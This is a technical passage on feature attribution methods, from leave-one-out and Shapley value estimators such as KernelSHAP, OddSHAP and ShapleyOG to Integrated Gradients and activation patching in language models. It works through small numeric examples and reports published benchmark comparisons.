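Neither method is exact when three or more features interact. The two-sided average credits each feature in a three-feature term with half of the term, instead of the third that the Shapley value gives it. If an output of 10 requires ten features at once, the two-sided average gives each feature 5, but its Shapley value is 1. For any single term, the error is at most half that of leave-one-out, although errors from different terms can add up or cancel.

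One of Mayer and Wüthrich's test functions shows how the average performs when every group of features interacts but the interactions among larger groups are modest. The function has four features, which add −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2 to a sum s when present, and its output is e^s − 1.

| Feature | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Added alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.79 | −0.39 | −0.59 |
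| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

The largest error falls from 0.27 with leave-one-out to less than 0.02 with the average. A harder function from the same paper has five features. The first two interact only with each other, while the other three also have interactions that involve all three at once. One order and its reverse gave exact scores for the first two features, because the larger interactions don't contain them and so can't affect their scores. For the fourth feature, they gave 1.48, while the Shapley value was 0.60.

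### The sum check

Unlike Shapley values, leave-one-out scores don't always add up to the total change in output, v(all) − v(none). When they don't, some features must interact. In the four-feature example, the scores add up to 0 + 0 + 7 + 4 = 11, but the output changes by 17. This check needs only one extra coalition value, v(none).

The formula for the gap shows what the check can miss. Leave-one-out counts each term once for every member of its group, so:

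sum of leave-one-out scores − total change = Σ (|T| − 1) m(T), over all non-empty groups T

Here the redundant pair contributes −10 and the synergistic pair +4, for a gap of −6. If features 3 and 4 together added 10 points instead of 4, the output would change by 23, and the leave-one-out scores would be 0, 0, 13 and 10, which also add up to 23. The check would pass, even though the Shapley values are 5, 5, 8 and 5 and leave-one-out still gives the default a score of 0.

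Comparing the two one-sided scores for each feature would reveal the problem. In the altered example, feature 1 scores 10 when added alone and 0 when removed, while feature 3 scores 3 when added alone and 13 when removed. If a feature's two scores match and features interact only in pairs, its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. If three or more features interact, the two scores can match and still be wrong. For instance, if a feature is part of a pair term of −6 and a triple term of +6, the terms cancel when it is removed, so its two scores are equal. Its Shapley value is 1 lower than those scores, because it receives half of −6 and a third of 6.

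The two-sided average can also be checked by its sum, which can be wrong only if groups of three or more features interact. A mismatch therefore shows that the average is not exact for every feature. In the exponential example, the averages add up to 0.24 instead of 0.22, and their individual errors are also small. The leave-one-out scores add up to −0.27, which has the wrong sign. Scores from an order and its reverse always add up correctly, even when the individual scores are wrong, so checking their sum cannot reveal these errors.

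### Measured comparisons

How much these errors matter in practice depends on the interactions in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues examined a sentiment model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the rating when added alone. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were both positive, because it softened "bad" and strengthened "enjoyable". Adding the word alone therefore gave the wrong direction for its effect in this example.

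*Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (Crabbé, Curth and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison from medical statistics, using neural networks that predict how much a treatment would help each individual. The researchers took real features from four datasets, with 39 to 100 features each, and simulated the outcomes so that they knew which features (about 40%) determined the response to treatment. They then measured the share of each explanation method's total score, ignoring signs, that went to those features.

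Shapley values and Integrated Gradients gave nearly identical results. Feature ablation, another name for leave-one-out, did slightly worse. Feature permutation, which swaps in values from other rows, did substantially worse. Ablation and permutation both change one feature at a time, so the gap between them must come from the replacement values rather than from interactions alone.

The good result for ablation is weaker evidence than it appears. The first experiment used linear outcome functions, so there was little interaction for ablation to miss. A second experiment passed weighted sums of features through nonlinear functions, which creates interactions, and ablation still followed closely behind. But the measure pools the credit of all the relevant features, so it can't detect errors in how a method divides credit among them. In the four-feature example, all four features are relevant,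 so leave-one-out would score perfectly even though it gives the default no credit.

Crabbé and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ways of building the prediction models. The models ranked in the same order with Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and ablation, so ablation was good enough for that comparison.

### Whether Shapley weights give the best ranking

Kwon and Zou argue that the Shapley value, treated so far as the right answer, can rank features worse than leave-one-out does. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size because its scores have to add up to the total change in output. Someone who only wants a ranking doesn't need that property, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. Other weights might work better if a feature's effect is more informative at some coalition sizes than at others.

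The WeightedSHAP paper tested rankings by revealing features in order of importance and measuring, after each one, how far the expected prediction given the revealed features was from the real prediction. The sum of these gaps is the error, which is lower when the most informative features come first. For a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the error was 1.65 for Shapley values (standard error 0.08) and 1.49 for leave-one-out (standard error 0.06). The paper's own method, WeightedSHAP, tries several sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest error, which was 0.77 in this test.

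WeightedSHAP has a built-in advantage here because its weights are chosen using the same measure used in the test. It can't do worse than the Shapley value if the Shapley value's equal weights are among the options. Results on real data are somewhat more independent evidence. On a fraud dataset, Kwon and Zou measured how well predictions from only the top-ranked features separated fraud from normal cases, which wasn't the measure they used to choose the weights. The top 14 features from WeightedSHAP scored 0.995, where 1 is perfect, and the Shapley ranking never reached that level.

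The argument also depends on the choice of replacement. Kwon and Zou used conditional replacement, under which correlated features interact even in a linear model. With background replacement, features in a linear model don't interact, so each feature's effect is the same at every coalition size and all the weightings give identical scores. Their simulation therefore shows that equal weights can be a poor way to rank features by the information they carry about a prediction, but not that Shapley values misrepresent how the linear model uses its inputs.

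Leave-one-out also had the largest estimation error of the three scores in their simulation, where each coalition value had to come from a model of the missing features. Its error was 9.23, compared with 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 6.16 for the Shapley value. WeightedSHAP doesn't save computation, because it needs estimates of a feature's effect at many coalition sizes. Those estimates took 20.7 seconds per prediction on the fraud data, while choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

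## Using many random perturbations: LIME and sampled Shapley values

The two-sided average can be inaccurate when three or more features interact, so the most widely used methods also test random coalitions of intermediate sizes.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple linear model to the way the complex model behaves around one input. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It works like this:

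1. Split the input into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image.
2. Draw random coalitions of these parts and build the matching inputs. An absent word gets a count of zero, and an absent patch takes the average colour of its neighbours.
3. Run the model on each of these inputs.
4. Give each result a weight π(S) that is larger the closer the altered input is to the original.
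5. Fit a linear model g that predicts the output from which parts are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

Lundberg and Lee write the last step as minimising

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − g(S))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the sampled coalitions and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations, which can push small coefficients to zero.

The closeness weights affect the scores even without sampling. In the four-feature example (10 for feature 1 or 2, 3 for feature 3, and 4 more for features 3 and 4 together), if the weight halves with each feature removed, a fit to all 16 coalitions with no penalty gives features 1 and 2 a score of 3.3 each, feature 3 a score of 5.7 and feature 4 a score of 2.7. These add up to 15, although the output changes by 17. If the weights fall faster, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0, 7 and 4. With equal weights they are 5, 5, 5 and 2, which match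 the Shapley values here because only pairs interact. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users pick the weights by rule of thumb, so the scores usually lack the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value.

LIME's scores also change between runs, because each run draws different coalitions and fits a different line. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) cites earlier research that found high variance in LIME when it uses too few samples. The penalty can make the changes look larger, since a small shift in a coefficient may add a feature to the explanation or remove it. Features 1 and 2 in the example have equal scores, so which one ranks first is random.

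Weighting by closeness adds to the noise when there are many features. A random coalition drawn from 100 features leaves out 50, give or take a few. If the weight halves with each missing feature, a handful of coalitions outweigh all the others. By the usual formula for effective sample size, a million weighted coalitions would then be equivalent to only about 27 equally weighted ones. If the weight fell by 5% per missing feature instead, the effective sample size would be 94% of the actual one, but the fit would mostly describe inputs with about half their features missing, which are not close to the original.

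### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition, but averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Two orders for the four-feature example give:

| Feature | Order 3, 1, 4, 2 | Order 1, 4, 3, 2 | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

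The estimates for features 3 and 4 happen to be correct. Those for features 1 and 2 are each off by 5 points, because both orders put feature 1 ahead of feature 2.

Averaging over more orders reduces this error, but halving the standard error always takes four times as many orders. Each order gives feature 1 either 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 5. The average over M independent orders therefore has a standard error of 5/√M, which is 0.5 points after 100 orders and 0.25 after 400.

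In the reference case, each order needs 99 new coalition values, and each value takes 100 evaluations. A hundred orders take about 990,000 evaluations, or 16.5 minutes, and 400 orders take 66 minutes. With a fixed baseline, 100 orders take about 10 seconds and 400 take about 40 seconds.

Using one random background row per order, instead of all 100, cuts the computation for each order by a factor of about 100. The estimate remains unbiased because the Shapley values of an average output equal the average of the Shapley values for each row. Each order gives a noisier estimate, but the same amount of computation covers about 100 times as many orders, which is usually worthwhile unless the order makes little difference. Covert and Lee applied a similar idea to two measures of global importance. They drew one data point per coalition, and found that averaging over the data for every coalition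 was too slow to run to convergence.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces the closeness weights with ones that lead to Shapley values. For a coalition S of d features, the weight is

μ(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fitted line to match the model exactly at both. With four features, coalitions of one or three features weigh 1/4 each and coalitions of two weigh 1/8. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, however strongly the features interact.

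In practice, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to these weights and fits an ordinary regression to the sample. The regression uses every sampled coalition to estimate every score, while permutation sampling uses each new value to estimate at most two.

By default, the SHAP library uses 2d + 2,048 coalitions for d features. With 100 features and 100 background rows, that means 2,248 coalitions and 224,800 evaluations, which take about 225 seconds. Leave-one-out takes 10 seconds with the same background rows, and the two-sided average takes 20. With a fixed baseline instead, the SHAP default takes just over two seconds.

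Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset to separate its error into noise and bias. Nearly all of the error was noise. The squared error from noise was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the noise took four times as many. They also built an unbiased version, but it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, depending on the dataset, so the tiny bias is well worth accepting here.

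### Adding the complement

Paired sampling, which Covert and Lee proposed for KernelSHAP, evaluates each coalition together with its complement. On their four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, with an average of about nine times.

The four-feature example shows why this helps. Features 1 and 3 together give an output of 13, but their Shapley values add up to only 10, so the extra 3 points are noise in the regression. The complement, features 2 and 4, gives 10, so the difference between the two outputs is 3. The Shapley values give the same difference: (5 + 5) − (5 + 2) = 3.

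The match holds for every coalition when features interact only in pairs. If both members of a pair are on the same side, that side's output contains their full interaction term, and their two scores contain half of it each. If they are on opposite sides, neither output contains the term, and the halves in their scores cancel. The match can fail when three features interact. If two are on one side and one is on the other, neither output contains the term, but the scores on one side contain two-thirds of it and the score on the other contains one-third.

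Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the value function into an odd part, half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, and an even part, half their sum. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the even part, whatever feature i adds by joining a coalition S, it subtracts by joining the coalition of all the other features outside S. The Shapley formula weights these two changes equally, so they cancel. Paired sampling fits the two parts separately, which stops the even part from adding noise to the scores.

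Pairing can also waste evaluations. Suppose a model returns 10 whenever at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. The outputs for a coalition and its complement always add up to 10, so the second evaluation adds no information. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for when pairing reduces the error of its estimator. In the published benchmarks, pairing nearly always helps.

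### Choosing coalition sizes

KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, about 20% of its draws contain either a single feature or all but one. Leverage SHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, chooses sizes using leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. For this regression, these scores make every coalition size equally likely, so the same two sizes get only 2% of the draws. For unbiased estimators, *Adalina* derives a distribution between these two distributions, which would give those sizes about 7%.

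Musco and Witter compared methods on models whose exact scores they could compute, allowing ten coalitions per feature. The table gives the median relative error, meaning the length of the vector of errors divided by the length of the vector of true scores. (The length is the square root of the sum of squares.)

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
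|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 120 | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Synthetic, correlated | 60 | 600 | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 790 | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 1,010 | 30% | 13% | 10% |

The library's version already uses paired sampling and avoids repeating coalitions, and these two changes account for most of the improvement over the basic method. Leverage SHAP roughly halves the remaining squared error on average, which reduces the error itself by about 30%. In separate tests, pairing cut Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size, while avoiding repeats made little difference when there were many features.

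If the library's error on the crime data is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would fall from 13% at 1,010 coalitions to roughly 8.5% at the default of 2,250. For a vector of scores with a length of 10 points, the typical error per feature would then be under 0.1 points. That is accurate enough to identify the main reasons for a loan denial unless the scores at the cut-off are nearly equal. Halving the error would take four times as many coalitions as the default, or 15 minutes in the reference case.

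Musco and Witter also prove that, for a given quality of fit, the number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The accuracy of the scores at that quality of fit depends on how close the value function is to linear. Both regression methods are exact for a purely additive function once they have enough different coalitions to solve for the scores, and their error grows as the function becomes less linear.

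### Modelling the interactions

Several newer methods replace the straight line with a more flexible stand-in for the value function, called a surrogate. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many existing estimators have the same leading error term. For m independently drawn coalitions and a surrogate h, it is

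mean squared error ≈ (1/m) × variance of [γ(S) × (v(S) − h(S))]

where γ(S) is the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula divided by the probability of drawing it. The unbiased KernelSHAP corresponds to h = 0, so its noise depends on the full size of the outputs, which explains its poor results. A good surrogate leaves only small residuals v(S) − h(S).

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses boosted decision trees as the surrogate. Its method, Regression MSR, fits the trees to the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' exact Shapley values with a fast algorithm, and adds an estimate of the residuals' Shapley values. Without this correction, any error in the trees would bias the scores. Fitting the trees on one part of the sample and estimating the correction on another removes the remaining bias. Across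 eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. With few coalitions, however, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP did better.

*PolySHAP* adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, then divides each fitted term equally among the features in it. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so a model of single features and pairs needs more than 5,050 coalitions, or over eight minutes in the reference case. Adding the pairs gains nothing with paired sampling, which already accounts for them. Including all the triples too would take more than 166,000 coalitions, or over four and a half hours.

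OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, models only the odd part. It describes the value function as a weighted sum of terms, one for each group of features. A term equals +1 if a coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Switching to the complement reverses a term's sign only if the group has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP can drop all even-sized groups, including pairs. It then uses boosted trees to find the most important odd-sized groups and includes only those in the regression. By default, it fits one term for every ten coalitions. With 100 features and 2,248 coalitions, this allows 125 interactions in addition to the 100 single-feature terms.

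Their benchmark allowed very roughly 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100,000. These are comparable only within a row because the models' outputs have different units.

| Task | Features | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | PolySHAP with triples | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 1,440 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
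| Images (neural network) | 16 | 1,705 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| House prices (trees) | 15 | 1,722 | 530 | 34 | 1.3 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| Cancer (trees) | 30 | 2,281 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| NHANES (trees) | 79 | 5,864 | 350 | 62 | 24 | – | 5.8 |
| Crime (trees) | 101 | 11,126 | 270,000 | 75,000 | 56,000 | – | 13,000 |

Squared error from sampling is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so these ratios also show how many times more coalitions the less accurate method would need to match the better one. On the crime data, permutation sampling has about 21 times OddSHAP's squared error, so it would need roughly 230,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP's accuracy with 11,126.

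The large gains all come from models made of decision trees, which suit methods that use trees to find interactions. A tree-specific algorithm can also compute exact scores for these models, and the researchers used it to obtain the true values. On the two neural networks, OddSHAP's squared error was only 1.7 and 2.7 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, and Regression MSR did slightly better than OddSHAP.

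The results of another method in the benchmark, which assumes that groups of five or more features never interact, suggest why. On the cancer data its error was even lower than OddSHAP's, but on the film reviews it was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues checked directly and found that interactions among large groups of features matter much more in the neural networks than in the trees. People most need an estimator for neural networks with many features, but the benchmark offers little evidence about these because exact scores to compare against are rarely available.

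### Choosing the next coalition from earlier results

The methods above all treat features alike when drawing coalitions. An adaptive method uses earlier results to decide which coalitions to evaluate next. An early example is SHEAR, from *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022). It uses gradients to find the few features that interact most strongly with each feature, then tries every combination of those few. With 16 evaluations per feature, it can cover three of these partners. EASE, from Liu and colleagues, fits a surrogate to a pilot sample and uses the same sample to learn where the residuals are large. It then draws more coalitions of the kinds that contribute most to the error. Liu and colleagues report that EASE has lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

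*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Each feature on which two coalitions differ makes the model treat them as less similar, by an amount learned from the data. If feature 7 matters little, two coalitions that differ only in feature 7 will have nearly the same value, so evaluating both would be wasteful. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values.

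ShaplEIG refits the process as results come in, so a single run with 2,048 coalitions can take up to 23 hours on top of the model evaluations. The method suits problems where computing each value takes very long, such as measuring a feature's importance by retraining the model without it.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same approach much faster. It models only the odd part of the value function, which halves the number of observations the process has to handle. It refits the process only when the number of coalitions reaches a power of two, and updates the results in between with little computation. It replaces a slow exact calculation with one that can run in parallel. On 15 test problems with up to 2,048 coalitions, these changes cut the overhead (the computing time apart from model evaluations) by a factor of 233 to 1,634. On the crime data, the overhead fell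 from 18 hours to less than a minute. The squared error was on average 3% higher than ShaplEIG's, though on individual problems it ranged from about half to one and a half times as large.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues then compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators. Averaged over 14 problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and it needed up to about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. It also had the lowest error on every problem with more than 20 features. It lost to other estimators on some smaller problems, and the researchers don't know what those problems have in common.

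### When the overhead is worth it

Pairing and leverage-score sampling add almost no computing time, so there is little reason to leave them out. It is harder to decide whether to use a method with substantial overhead, since the same time could be used to evaluate more coalitions with plain sampling.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues compared total computing times under several assumed times for evaluating one coalition. At 0.01 seconds per coalition, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lowest error for the same total time, at budgets of up to several thousand coalitions. On the larger problems, its overhead was about a minute for 2,048 coalitions, a few minutes for 4,096 and a quarter of an hour for 8,192.

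The reference case, at 0.1 seconds per coalition, is right at this threshold. With 2,048 coalitions, ShapleyOG would need about 205 seconds to run the model and another minute for its own calculations. With a fixed baseline, a coalition takes only 1 millisecond, so plain sampling could use that extra minute to evaluate 60,000 more coalitions. That is about 30 times as many, which cuts its noise by a factor of more than five. A graphics processor that evaluates all 100 background rows at once can also favor plain sampling by reducing the time per coalition. The choice of method therefore depends on the actual time per coalition, which is easy to measure beforehand.

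Simple methods also compare well when the budget is very small. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP has too little data for its regression, so it uses the scores from its boosted trees without correcting their bias. If the features interact mostly in pairs, more elaborate methods can't improve much on the two-sided average.

Evaluating more coalitions is also of little use once most of the error comes from the background sample. The estimate in the earlier credit bureau example had a standard error of 0.5 points because it used only 100 background rows to represent the whole population. If sampling coalitions adds independent noise of 0.25 points, the total error is about 0.56 points. Evaluating four times as many coalitions with the same rows halves the sampling noise but lowers the total only to about 0.52. A larger background sample would then help more than a better estimator.

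## Replacing perturbations with gradients

For the estimators so far, we only need to run the model and read its output. If we also have access to the inside of a neural network, we can compute the gradients for every feature in one backward pass.

### Gradient times input change

A gradient is a rate, so a common score multiplies it by the distance between the feature's value and its baseline value r:

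score of i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, using the gradient at x

Multiplying the gradient for feature i at x by xᵢ − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the feature's baseline value, estimates its leave-one-out score. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the feature moves to its baseline, so it is exact for a linear model. Using a background sample instead of a single baseline needs no extra runs, because the gradient at x is the same for every row and averaging over the rows only replaces rᵢ with the feature's average.

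A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward run, so computing these scores takes about 3 milliseconds in the reference case, compared with 100 milliseconds to ten seconds for leave-one-out.

The gradient estimate fails where the output has levelled off, or saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 2 to 0 would lower the output by 1, so the leave-one-out score is 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient-based score is also zero. A confident classifier is often saturated, because its probability is already close to 1 and a small change to any feature barely moves it.

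### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

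The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), as Shapley values do. A program approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(r) and adding points if the two differ. This check would catch the error in the saturation example when five points, one at the end of each fifth of the line, give 0.8 instead of 1. It can't show whether the baseline was a good choice, because it only tests the arithmetic.

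Each point takes a forward and a backward pass. In the reference case with a fixed baseline, 20 points take about 60 milliseconds, 50 take 150 and 300 take 0.9 seconds. With 100 features, Integrated Gradients is slower than leave-one-out if it uses more than about 33 points. It is much faster only when there are many more features. For the 50,176 pixels of a small image, leave-one-out would take 50 seconds at the same speed, while Integrated Gradients with 50 points would still take 150 milliseconds. Using all 100 background rows as baselines multiplies the time by 100. It is faster to draw a random row and a random position on its line for each gradient, which gives the same answer on average with some added noise.

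### How gradients relate to leave-one-out and Shapley values

The four-feature example shows how these methods are related. Let each feature have a presence z between 0 and 1, the probability that it keeps its real value. If the features are kept or dropped independently, the average output is

F(z) = 10(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂) + 3z₃ + 4z₃z₄

| Feature | Gradient | With no features present | With all present | Average along the line |
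|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10(1 − z₂) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10(1 − z₁) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 + 4z₄ | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 4z₃ | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With no features present, the gradients equal the scores from adding each feature alone. With all features present, they equal the leave-one-out scores. Their averages along the straight line between these two points equal the Shapley values.

For any value function, averaging the gradient of F over α from 0 to 1, with every feature's presence set to α, gives the exact Shapley values. F contains each interaction term m(T) multiplied by the presences of all the features in T. The term's gradient with respect to one of those presences is m(T) × α^(|T| − 1), which averages to m(T)/|T|, that feature's Shapley share of the term. If features interact only in pairs, the gradient is linear in α, so the single gradient at α = ½ gives the exact Shapley values.

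A network's ordinary gradients are not gradients of F. Setting a default record to 0.5 is different from giving it a 50% chance of being 1, because the network's output at 0.5 may not equal the average of its outputs at 0 and 1. Computing F itself would require running the network on many coalitions, which gradients were meant to avoid.

For example, suppose a network computes the last part of the output as 3x₃ + 4x₃x₄², where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so every coalition has the same value as before and the Shapley values are still 5 and 2. But Integrated Gradients gives 4.33 to feature 3 and 2.67 to feature 4. The plain gradient for feature 4 at the real input is 8, twice its leave-one-out score.

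Sundararajan and colleagues give another example where the output is the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, the first input is the smaller one along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are restored. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For yes-or-no features, the Shapley answer seems easier to defend, since half a default record doesn't mean anything and the network wasn't trained on any.

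The theory behind Integrated Gradients doesn't settle the choice either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves corrected versions. But Shapley values average over many paths, so a theorem about single paths doesn't rule them out.

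### Noisy and missing gradients

In large networks, the gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the input and averages their gradients. Twenty copies take about 60 milliseconds in the reference case. Smoothing doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise of about 0.1 would still give a gradient of zero.

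Even a noiseless gradient describes only the network, which may have learned the wrong slopes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested this with a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system whose equations are known. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data, but where they were most accurate, its gradients and attribution scores could be furthest from those derived from the equations.

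Some models provide no useful gradients. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A model available only over the internet usually returns outputs without gradients. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text, researchers take the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the network.

### Scoring components inside a network

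Researchers who study how neural networks work also want to score the networks' internal components. In a language model, these include attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each word's position separately. A component's output on a given input is called its activation.

Activation patching scores these components by replacing them one at a time. A typical test uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". It works like this:

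1. Run the model on this prompt and record how strongly it favours "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, such as one with the names swapped, and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, and record how far the preference moves.
4. Repeat step 3 for each component.

Apart from its sign, the result is a leave-one-out score with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. It requires one run per component, and language models have a great many components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Patching them all would take a month even at 1 millisecond per run, which is far faster than a model of that size can run.

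Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, the estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the preference with respect to a)

This method takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that the method is essentially gradient times input change, applied inside the network.

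### Missed effects and the AtP* corrections

Attribution patching also has the saturation problem. An attention head gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If nearly all the weight is on one word, a small change to the head's inputs barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing those inputs entirely could shift the weight to another word.

Kramár and colleagues identify a second problem, when a component has opposing effects. Suppose it adds 5 points to the output directly and removes 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

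AtP* is a corrected version of attribution patching. It recalculates the attention weights exactly after each change and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two forward passes. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries one of two opposing effects, that effect can no longer cancel the other.

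Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching then reveals which estimates were too high, but an important component with a low estimate may never be patched. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and AtP* further reduced the number of important components missed. They tested only how well the methods ranked components, not whether the sizes of the estimates were right.

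### Agreement with full patching

Agreement between attribution patching and full patching varies widely for larger components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two on 100 pairs of name prompts and found a correlation of 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Their own method, RelP, reached a correlation of 0.956 with full patching, using the same number of passes as attribution patching. RelP changes the rules of the backward pass, for instance by treating attention weights as constants, so that credit passes more steadily through the nonlinear parts of the network.

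*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar spread between two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and measured layer effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. Good agreement in one model is therefore little reason to trust the estimates in another. Kramár and colleagues advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where the changes are large and the linear estimate is more likely to fail. This is often practical because even large networks have only dozens of layers.

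For attention heads, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared several corrections. They write the error of attribution patching as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, where δ = a′ − a

H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. A second backward pass computes the first part of the error, which the method can then add to the estimate. If the change δ is large, the method can split it into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

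The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "facts" prompts test recall of a fact, and the contrasting prompt has one token replaced at random.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
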